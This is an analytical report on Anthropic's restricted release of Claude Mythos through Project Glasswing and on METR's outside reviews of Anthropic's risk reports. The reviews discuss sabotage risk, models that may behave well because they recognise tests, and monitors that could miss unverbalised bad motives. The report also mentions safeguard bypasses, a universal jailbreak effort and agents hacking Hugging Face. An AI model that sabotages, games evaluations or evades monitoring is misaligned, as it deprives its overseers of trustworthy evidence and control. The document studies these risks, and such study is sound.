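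Larger versions followed in May and August, and OpenAI released the largest on 5 November. *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019) reported that the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but had found some support for its original worry. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of the largest version's writing at 6.91 out of 10, slightly above the August version's 6.72. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the largest version's text, which the company thought was not accurate enough to rely on alone.

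Some researchers saw the warning as publicity. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its model and spreading fear while making the work harder to reproduce. OpenAI had no product to sell in February 2019, so it lost no sales by withholding the model. That July, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in the company. These events are about equally consistent with a publicity stunt and with sincere caution, because OpenAI gave up so little by withholding the model.

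A claim that a model is too dangerous to release is easier to test as three separate claims: the model can do serious harm, people can't do similar harm with tools they already have, and withholding it gives somebody time to prepare. OpenAI's case for withholding GPT-2 was weakest on the third. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own full-size copy of the model, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI had gained about six months, which outside researchers used mainly to study misuse and detection.

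### What Anthropic announced in April 2026

Anthropic made a similar announcement on 7 April 2026, when its CEO was Dario Amodei, who had co-written the GPT-2 paper. It described its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as exceptionally good at finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that attackers can use) and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of them). InfoQ (2026) reported that Reddit users discussed whether the announcement was marketing and brought up GPT-2.

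In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally, but it hoped to offer models of the same class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. This gave outsiders a condition to hold the company to.

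Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic made the model available to 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) they put in and $125 per million the model produced.

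Anthropic published its technical evidence on the same day. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Mythos found it, along with several dozen other problems, in about a thousand searches that cost less than $20,000 in total. The team also tested the model on flaws in the Firefox browser. Mythos wrote working exploits for them 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts.

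Programmers can check the OpenBSD flaw because OpenBSD's developers have fixed it. But more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, and Anthropic withheld their details so that attackers could not use them. For some of these, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Writing a different document that produces the same code is practically impossible, so a hash shows that Anthropic had a particular report when it published the hash, but not that the flaw in the report is real or serious.

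Carlini and colleagues promised to reveal each of these documents within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software. The 135 days start only when Anthropic reports the flaw, so a flaw it never reports could stay secret indefinitely.

The claim about severity rested on a small sample of 198 reports. Contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed them and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. From this, the team estimated that the remaining findings might include more than a thousand critical flaws. In September, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compared the model's ratings with those of the people who maintain the software, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). The model had rated 91.5% of the findings as high or critical, but the maintainers rated only 51.3% that highly. Maintainers may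 prefer to play down flaws in their own work, but the gap is large enough that the original estimate was probably too high.

### When comparable models reached the public

On 2 June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join the project. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, and described its safeguards as "robust enough for a general release". The safeguards may have passed their last tests that week, or the earlier post may have been out of date when it appeared, but outsiders cannot tell. The company did disclose that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a technique that would unlock a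 whole class of harmful behaviour.

The public got a comparable model, Fable 5, after nine weeks, but Anthropic had not released everything it had withheld. When Fable 5's filters detected a request about cybersecurity, they passed it to a weaker model. Anthropic reserved Mythos 5, the same underlying model without those filters, for Glasswing participants. It extended access in August and opened a programme for security professionals to apply to in October. Calling this a reversal, from "too dangerous" in April to "on sale" in June, overlooks the difference between the two versions.

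Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that the bypass had exposed nothing unusual, because less capable models, including some from rivals, could find the same vulnerabilities.

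That is a reasonable test, and it applies equally to Anthropic's claims in April. The start-up AISLE claims that even some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to show what Mythos could do. AISLE's result makes those flaws weaker evidence of a new danger, but it does not show that the small models could have replaced Mythos, because recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

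### Four explanations for the restriction

Anthropic said it restricted Mythos because the model was dangerous, but it could also have been short of computing capacity, looking for publicity, or giving its partners an advantage. It could have had several of these motives at once, so outsiders can ask what they would expect to have seen if each were the main one.

| Main reason | What should follow | What would count against it |
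|---|---|---|
| Danger | Independent testers find much better attack skills, and the public version blocks them | Models already on sale do just as well |
| Shortage of capacity | High prices and usage limits, with wider access as costs fall | The company restricts one kind of task and leaves others open |
| Publicity | Dramatic claims that shrink when outsiders test them | Tests confirm the claims, and the company keeps restrictions that annoy customers |
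| Advantage for partners | Partners keep exclusive access for a long time | Access soon spreads to their competitors |

Opinions from the first week do little to help choose between these. For example, the software developer Simon Willison titled his 7 April post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). That was a sensible view, but it is not independent evidence of the danger if it was based on Anthropic's announcement.

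### Independent tests of the model's abilities

AISI gave Mythos a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. On average it finished 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

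OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later also completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos completed it in 6 of 10, and completed a second simulation that no model had solved before in 3 of 10. Ten attempts each are too few to reliably tell the two models apart on the first attack. If they were equally good and had nine successes between them, a gap of three or more would appear by chance about 37% of the time.

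A broader comparison suggests that the difference between Mythos and GPT-5.5 was real. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (plausible range 3 to 13), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). Some sceptics had concluded that the two models were equal based on results for an early version of Mythos, or on tests where both models scored close to the maximum.

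The evidence that Mythos was much better at finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI found that 21 organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic was also paying for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos reported five problems in curl, a widely used data-transfer program that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools. The maintainers confirmed one of the five as a vulnerability, of low severity.

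This distinction matters because the model's skill at turning flaws into complete attacks was a primary reason Anthropic restricted it, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). The independent evidence is also strongest for this skill. The paper dates from May, after the decision, but the technical post of 7 April had already emphasised exploits.

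Sceptics also pointed out that GPT-5.5's launch had not led to a catastrophe. But Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI, too, gave only vetted users unrestricted access to its models' hacking abilities. The safe launch is therefore weak evidence about what would have happened without those restrictions.

### The count of fixed flaws

In November 2026, VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. VulnCheck counted 217 findings marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). In its post, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck noted that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only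 15 fixes.

Anthropic's dashboard gives a higher figure for the same date:

| Stage, at 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 629 |
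| Marked as fixed in the ledger, according to VulnCheck | 217 |

Garrity had found a similar mismatch in September, when the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger showed 202. He suspected that AI had helped produce the ledger and that nobody had checked it properly. But Anthropic had updated the ledger rarely and in bulk, so it may just have been out of date. Until the company explains the difference, outsiders should treat 217 as the number they can trace and 629 as the company's estimate.

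The choice of denominator changes the impression even more. The 217 fixes are 0.6% of everything the models flagged, but most of those flags have not been reviewed by a human or reported to a maintainer. The 629 patches are 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported. The 94.2% "true positive" rate in Anthropic (2026) covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, and it counts real bugs that someone else had already reported or that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Nearly two-thirds of the reports went to maintainers without this review, and curl's team decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

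These figures are good evidence that Glasswing has helped open-source software less than April's headlines suggested, but poor evidence about whether Mythos was dangerous. An attacker needs only one working flaw, and a long list of real, unfixed flaws would make an unrestricted model more dangerous. A low number of fixes would undermine the warning only if maintainers were ignoring the reports because the flaws were trivial. The gap in severity ratings suggests that some reports were ignored for this reason, but many maintainers are volunteers with too little time to act on them.

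VulnCheck sells vulnerability information, so it has an interest in how people see a rival source. Its count also leaves out much of the project. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) checked VulnCheck's criticism against Anthropic's data and found that part of it relied on a misreading. He also noted that outsiders cannot see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, but nobody outside the project can check that total.

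### Computing capacity and favoured partners

Anthropic was probably short of computing capacity. When it launched Fable 5, it included the model in subscriptions for only two weeks and promised to restore it when capacity allowed. Fable 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview. If it was also cheaper to run, that may help explain why the wait lasted nine weeks.

A chip shortage does not explain why the restriction took this form. A company without enough chips can raise its prices or limit usage, as Anthropic did in June. It doesn't need to select customers who maintain critical software, and it has no reason to block questions about hacking while answering questions about finance. The $100 million in free use is weaker evidence against a shortage than it seems, because about 50 organisations need far less capacity than the general public.

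The partners did benefit. Amazon and Google, both investors in Anthropic, sold access to Mythos through their cloud services. Anthropic reported in May that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times as many patches as usual. SecurityPal (2026), a vendor that writes about the industry, contrasted this with only 75 fixes in open-source software by then. But large companies have engineers who can repair their own products, so the gap could have appeared without favouritism.

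There is little evidence that Anthropic limited early access mainly to help its partners, though that may have been a welcome side effect. A company trying to protect the most people would also have chosen many of the same partners, because their software runs on so many machines. Anthropic widened access within two months, which weakened any advantage the first group had. Amazon's researchers also produced the report that led to Fable 5's suspension, so at least one large partner was willing to expose a weakness in the product.

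Publicity is harder to rule out as an additional motive. Anthropic also held back Model 2, which its researchers were using that summer, and disclosed it without fanfare in a risk report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggested that the model might be too specialised to sell, too dangerous, or likely to help competitors. The episode suggests that Anthropic does not always publicise the models it withholds, but a company may still do so when it would make a good story.

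### Why a profitable warning can still be true

The skill that makes Mythos dangerous also makes it valuable. A model that can break into a bank's systems can help the bank find its weaknesses first, and the bank will pay for that. If the warning is true, Anthropic will probably gain customers from it. But it might also gain them from a false warning, at least for a while, so its profit is weak evidence about whether the warning is true.

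The profit gives Anthropic a reason to exaggerate, so outsiders should discount its estimate of a thousand critical flaws more than they would if it came from someone with nothing to sell. But they should discount only the claims that depend on the company's word. That doesn't include the number of steps Mythos completed in the simulated attack, because AISI measured the model's performance itself.

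The drawbacks Anthropic accepted are better evidence of its motive than the benefits. Fable 5's filters blocked some harmless requests, and Anthropic made them stricter after the June suspension, although this interrupted ordinary programming more often. If Anthropic had wanted only publicity, it would not have needed to annoy paying customers for months. Government pressure may also explain the stricter filters, but the original filters predate the export controls.

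A warning can also cost a company sales, because officials who are told a model is dangerous may agree and take it off the market. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The request suggests that officials took the danger seriously, though they may have relied partly on what the companies told them.

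The evidence supports Anthropic's claim that Mythos was much better than earlier models at writing exploits, but is weaker for its claims about how many severe flaws the model had found. It is less clear whether the restriction gave defenders enough time. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. In August, it said the restriction had given defenders "a window of time" before similar models became widely available. OpenAI announced in September that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. By November, most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported were still unpatched.

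Anthropic could have made its decision easier to judge by saying in April exactly which tests its safeguards would have to pass. It promised only that they would be strong enough, then decided for itself in June that they were. In November it paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

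## Anthropic's risk reports and the outside reviews of them

Anthropic also decides for itself how dangerous its models are, but since October 2025 it has let METR read some of the unpublished evidence and publish an opinion. METR has generally agreed with Anthropic's conclusions while criticising the arguments behind them. Outsiders should consider the criticism as well as the agreement, because a company that reaches the right conclusion through weak reasoning may get the next one wrong.

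### The first three reviews

The first review concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. It argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while attempting them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

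For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report, a draft critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, samples of test data, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that the model did not reach a higher danger level. The review says METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report. Anthropic answered a checklist of assumptions that METR's assessment depended on, but METR could not publish the answers.

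METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might act on bad motives "instinctively", with no visible reasoning for a monitor to catch, though METR thought this unlikely. Anthropic had redacted technical details about its training methods, data filtering and internal research, and had marked each cut where it occurred. METR thought the cuts struck a reasonable balance, and it named the two that affected its assessment: an estimate of how much more computation Anthropic had used to train Opus 4, and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4.

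An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant problems, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Anthropic fixed many of the original problems between the two versions, although METR also found some new ones. The public therefore read a better argument than the one METR first received, but learned less about how carefully Anthropic reasons without help. METR acknowledged that its methods would not have withstood a company trying to game the review.

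In March 2026, METR dealt with the first of these problems by publishing two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the 11 February version and one of Anthropic's 3 March revision. METR advised readers to use the first review because it assessed the report as Anthropic had originally written it. METR again saw an unredacted copy and other private material. It also had its own evidence, including a measurement of how long a task the model could complete and early results from tests it had not released (METR, 2026).

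METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It worried most that Opus 4.6 may have behaved well in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests. The tests had already missed some minor misbehaviour, so METR suspected there was more to find. It was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

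Anyone could have observed those uneventful weeks, so METR's agreement rested partly on evidence that outsiders already had. That evidence does not exist for a model that a company uses only internally, such as Model 2, which Anthropic's researchers relied on in the summer of 2026, so a reviewer depends much more on what the company provides.

METR's next review, in May 2026, was its most critical. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR did not think the report adequately supported this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR found the sample too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative, which could matter in a survey this small.

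METR also objected to the argument itself, saying that Anthropic had concentrated on whether AI could fully automate research and had overlooked the danger that AI might greatly speed up AI research well before then. Six months later, METR found evidence of such a speed-up at Anthropic.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on the original report's evidence alone, but by May it also had results from its own tests, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a major field. The agreement is therefore evidence that Opus 4.6 was safe, but not that Anthropic had assessed it well. Anthropic planned to revise the report in response, and METR reviewed the expected changes separately.

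This report contained no specific redactions for METR to assess, but much of the evidence was private, so counting redactions would not show how much was withheld. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic summarised internal tests, internal monitoring and the staff survey without publishing them, and that METR did not examine whether it was right to leave them out.

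### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much more direct access to the evidence for its next large study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic supplied training metrics, figures on computing and headcount, forecasts for a future model, and unreleased models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

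Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applied only to well-specified tasks, where an evaluator can state the goal clearly and grade the result. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the limit to well-specified tasks.

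The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is because, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its other assumptions, particularly about how the difficulty of the test problems is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. We can therefore be fairly confident that progress had sped up, but much less confident that its pace had doubled.

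Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later increase look larger. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 probably exaggerates the change, or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case 1.9 may be the better guide.

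Outsiders could not have produced the 1.9 estimate because it depends on scores for unreleased models. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at its old rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a single jump harder to believe. Mowshowitz also thought the result had surprised METR's own team. If so, it is slightly more credible, since the evaluators were not looking for it.

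METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. If progress was twice as fast and the causes add together, AI added 80% of the original pace and other factors added 20%. METR was confident that Anthropic had not achieved the increase by expanding its training compute faster. It thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

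In informal polls on Slack, staff estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. It does not necessarily conflict with the twofold estimate, because AI speeds up only part of a research project. Suppose that staff work used to take 55% of the time and waiting for computers took the other 45%. If AI makes the staff work 12 times faster, the project takes

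0.45 + (0.55 ÷ 12) ≈ 0.50

of its former time, so it finishes about twice as fast. Even infinitely fast staff could not make it much more than 2.2 times as fast, because the waiting would remain.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Press coverage repeated this claim, including Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR, which also had the private version, found that Anthropic had been much less sure of this claim in that version.

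Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the same document that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

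The public statement may have been literally true, but it hid how close the estimate was. A reader who knew only that research was significantly faster, but less than twice as fast, might have guessed 1.5. Suppose the uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3:

| Central estimate | Chance that the true figure is above 2 |
|---|---|
| 1.5, a reader's guess | 5% |
| 1.9, allowing for Anthropic's view that its estimate was too high | 37% |
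| 1.97, the indicator METR calculated | 46% |

The standard deviation is invented, but any reasonable value gives a similar contrast. The public wording suggested that Anthropic was clearly below the line, while the private evidence put the probability that it was below the line fairly close to 50%.

The number 2 mattered because Anthropic's own rules use it. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, under the policy in force since July, the company meets its threshold for dramatic acceleration if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic's conclusion about its research-automation threshold also helps determine whether it must commission a full outside review, so the company had a stake in that conclusion.

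METR published a review of this part of the August report on the same day as its acceleration assessment. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, concluded from the published material that Anthropic had crossed it.

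In the first week of November, Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended version on 10 November, it said it had done so. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

Anthropic's policy allows it to rely on either observed or expected speed-ups, and METR's estimates were uncertain enough for the company to reject the claim that it had already observed a twofold speed-up. But by relying on expectations, the company could accept that it had met the threshold without conceding that its August wording had been misleading. In a prospectus, the amended statement also served both to warn investors of a danger and to tell them that the company's products were improving quickly.

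When a company reports that a figure is below one of its own thresholds, outsiders should ask for the central estimate, the likely range, and which way the company thinks it may be wrong. Anthropic had given its central estimate and the likely direction of error in the private report. Trade secrecy seems a poor justification for the public wording, because a rival would learn hardly anything more from "about 2" than from "less than 2".

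The August wording and the survey summary that METR criticised in May were both more reassuring than the evidence behind them. Two examples are too few to show that Anthropic misleads deliberately, but they give readers some reason to expect that its rounding and simplifications will make its findings sound more reassuring.

### How to read a redaction statement

METR uses a short redaction statement to disclose whether its findings depend on hidden material. The four most relevant statements describe quite different arrangements:

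| METR publication | The company's power over it | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on four companies, February to March 2026 | Could remove its own non-public information, but not block the report | Nothing else important to the conclusions was missing, except where noted |
| Review of the August report's section on misalignment, 20 October 2026 | Could block the review or cut any part | Anthropic cut nothing |
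| Review of the August report's section on automated research, 5 November 2026 | Could remove non-public information | METR had described every important cut |
| Acceleration assessment, 5 November 2026 | Could remove non-public information | Anthropic had cut most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Misalignment is a model's tendency to pursue goals its developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was comparatively light. It was based only on Anthropic's internal report, under terms agreed before METR gained wider access. Anthropic removed nothing from this review, over which it had the most power, but removed a great deal from the acceleration assessment, over which it had less.

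METR had seen far more sensitive material for the assessment, so there was more to remove. The additional redactions therefore don't show that Anthropic became more secretive in two weeks. An evaluator who sees very little can publish all of it, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of openness. Outsiders should first check what the evaluator was allowed to see.

If METR says that nothing important is missing, readers can judge its argument on the published evidence. The more readily METR flags problems, the more its assurance should count. Suppose companies remove something important from 50 of every 100 reviews. If METR flagged 45 of these, it would say that nothing important was missing from the other 55, and it would be wrong about 5 of them, or 9%. If it flagged only 25, it would be wrong about 25 of the other 75, or a third.

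For its four-company *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR flagged a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The report calls this a subjective judgement and acknowledges that companies removed some interesting supporting details without readers being told. If METR flagged no redactions, it judged that any missing material was not highly relevant, but another expert might have disagreed.

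The statement on the acceleration assessment was heavily qualified. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It reported Anthropic's explanation that the cuts protected information that could speed up other developers, but did not endorse that explanation, although it had endorsed the redactions in October 2025. Readers had to depend on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", according to the assessment as quoted by Brinsa.

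Readers depend most on the hidden evidence for METR's conclusion that it found no bottleneck likely to stop progress from accelerating further. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks. This conclusion matters at least as much as the current speed of progress, because it concerns what happens next. Readers depend less on the hidden evidence for the current speed, since METR's overall judgement of about 2 is close to the public benchmark estimate of 1.9.

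Mowshowitz suspects that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. He may be right, since METR found much of the redacted evidence more informative. But METR also warned that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it. Outsiders therefore shouldn't assume that reading any single redacted document would settle the matter.

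### Publishing evidence as well as verdicts

Six weeks before the assessment appeared, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* against leaving outsiders in this position. She was giving her own views, not METR's. Cotra thinks much of the talk about "verifying" companies' safety claims is premature, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model that does well on a test of its values may just have learned in training to pass the test.

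She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, testing their own hypotheses and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. Other scientists would still have to trust an evaluator not to lie about what it found, but they could read the evidence and decide for themselves what it meant.

Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could copy each other's safety methods, which is hard now because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the industry, who stand to gain less than company employees from moving quickly, could join the debate. Outsiders could also judge the quality of the evaluators' work. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can easily tell whether it investigated well, and a company can choose a friendly evaluator with little risk of exposure.

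The dispute over METR's benchmark estimate shows the value of this. Because METR published its alternative results, readers know that other reasonable assumptions give 1.1 or 2.9. They can argue about which assumptions are best, which they cannot do for bottlenecks.

Her proposal is harder to apply to evidence about how AI speeds up research. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, now Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs go faster. He has an obvious interest in keeping them private. But people who fear rapid progress also have some reason to accept his argument, because a detailed account of what speeds up research would help anyone trying to speed it up.

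The case for openness is therefore stronger for some kinds of evidence than for others. If a company publishes how it catches misbehaving models, rivals can make their own models safer, although the same details might help someone evade the monitoring. If it publishes which research methods work best, rivals can build more powerful models sooner. Summary figures fall in between, and many of them, like METR's figure of 1.97, reveal little about how the company achieved its results.

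Cotra accepts that evaluators will sometimes have to redact trade secrets and will sometimes lack the time to publish everything. Her example of what is feasible is METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR published an appendix on its methods but did not publish its prompts or code, and Cotra thinks a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could.

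Another option is to show the hidden evidence to a second reader whose access does not depend on the company's permission. Kelsey Piper, the journalist who exposed OpenAI's exit agreements, has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. Legislators would need technical advisers to understand the material, and some of it might leak. But if those advisers reached the same conclusions as METR, outsiders would have much better reason to believe those conclusions.

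### METR's independence, staff and authority

Until that happens, outsiders have to decide how far to trust METR. It took no payment from Anthropic for the acceleration assessment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR discloses that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given it access and tokens. Free use of a model is worth money to an organisation that tests models, though METR has other resources. In August 2026, it reported in its *Updates* that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

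METR depends more on the companies' cooperation than on their money. In the four-company report, it acknowledged that its work relies on strong working relationships with them and that this affected what it wrote. It pushed back on redactions only when the missing material seemed fairly important. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions, and it avoided drawing attention to differences between companies.

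A commenter on METR's summary of that report argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That is probably true of most voluntary reviews. It does not make METR's conclusions wrong, and METR chose to publish this information about itself. But METR's criticisms deserve more weight than its reassurances, because it could have lost some goodwill by writing in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, and it took no comparable chance when it agreed that the risk was low.

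METR's staff is small for the amount of work. Two and a half people for eleven weeks comes to about 27 person-weeks, which is not long to understand how a frontier company does research. During the second half of 2026, METR also evaluated a new Anthropic model before release, investigated the Hugging Face incident and took part in a three-week attempt to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring. The company's staff will usually know more than the evaluators, who may therefore not know which documents to request.

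Companies have a legitimate reason to be careful about what they share with METR, because attackers could target it. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in a later incident probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

METR also has no authority over Anthropic. It could not compel the company to hand over a document or stop it from training a model, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests during the assessment. If a company withholds a document that METR does not know about, no redaction statement will mention it. Legally required audits can address some of these weaknesses, but METR's reviews have so far depended on the company's consent.

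In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic promised METR's team access similar to an employee's and said METR would publish the results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic could require some redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company could not veto METR's conclusions.

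This is an improvement on the terms for the misalignment review, which Anthropic could have blocked altogether, and on the WilmerHale inquiry at OpenAI, where the company announced the findings itself. An evaluator who can publish an unwelcome conclusion has some power even without publishing the supporting evidence, because the company then has to explain why outsiders should not believe the conclusion.

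Anthropic also wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems closer to meeting the financial part of this standard than the operational part, since it cannot do this kind of work without access. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face was in early talks to become an evaluator for Anthropic, so she was also describing work her employer might do.

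Anthropic has a different relationship with the consulting firm Accenture, which it is paying to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself thought pooled or government funding would be better. If Accenture and METR reach the same conclusion, outsiders should ask whether the two examined the evidence separately before treating this as independent agreement.

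### One company in depth, or four at once
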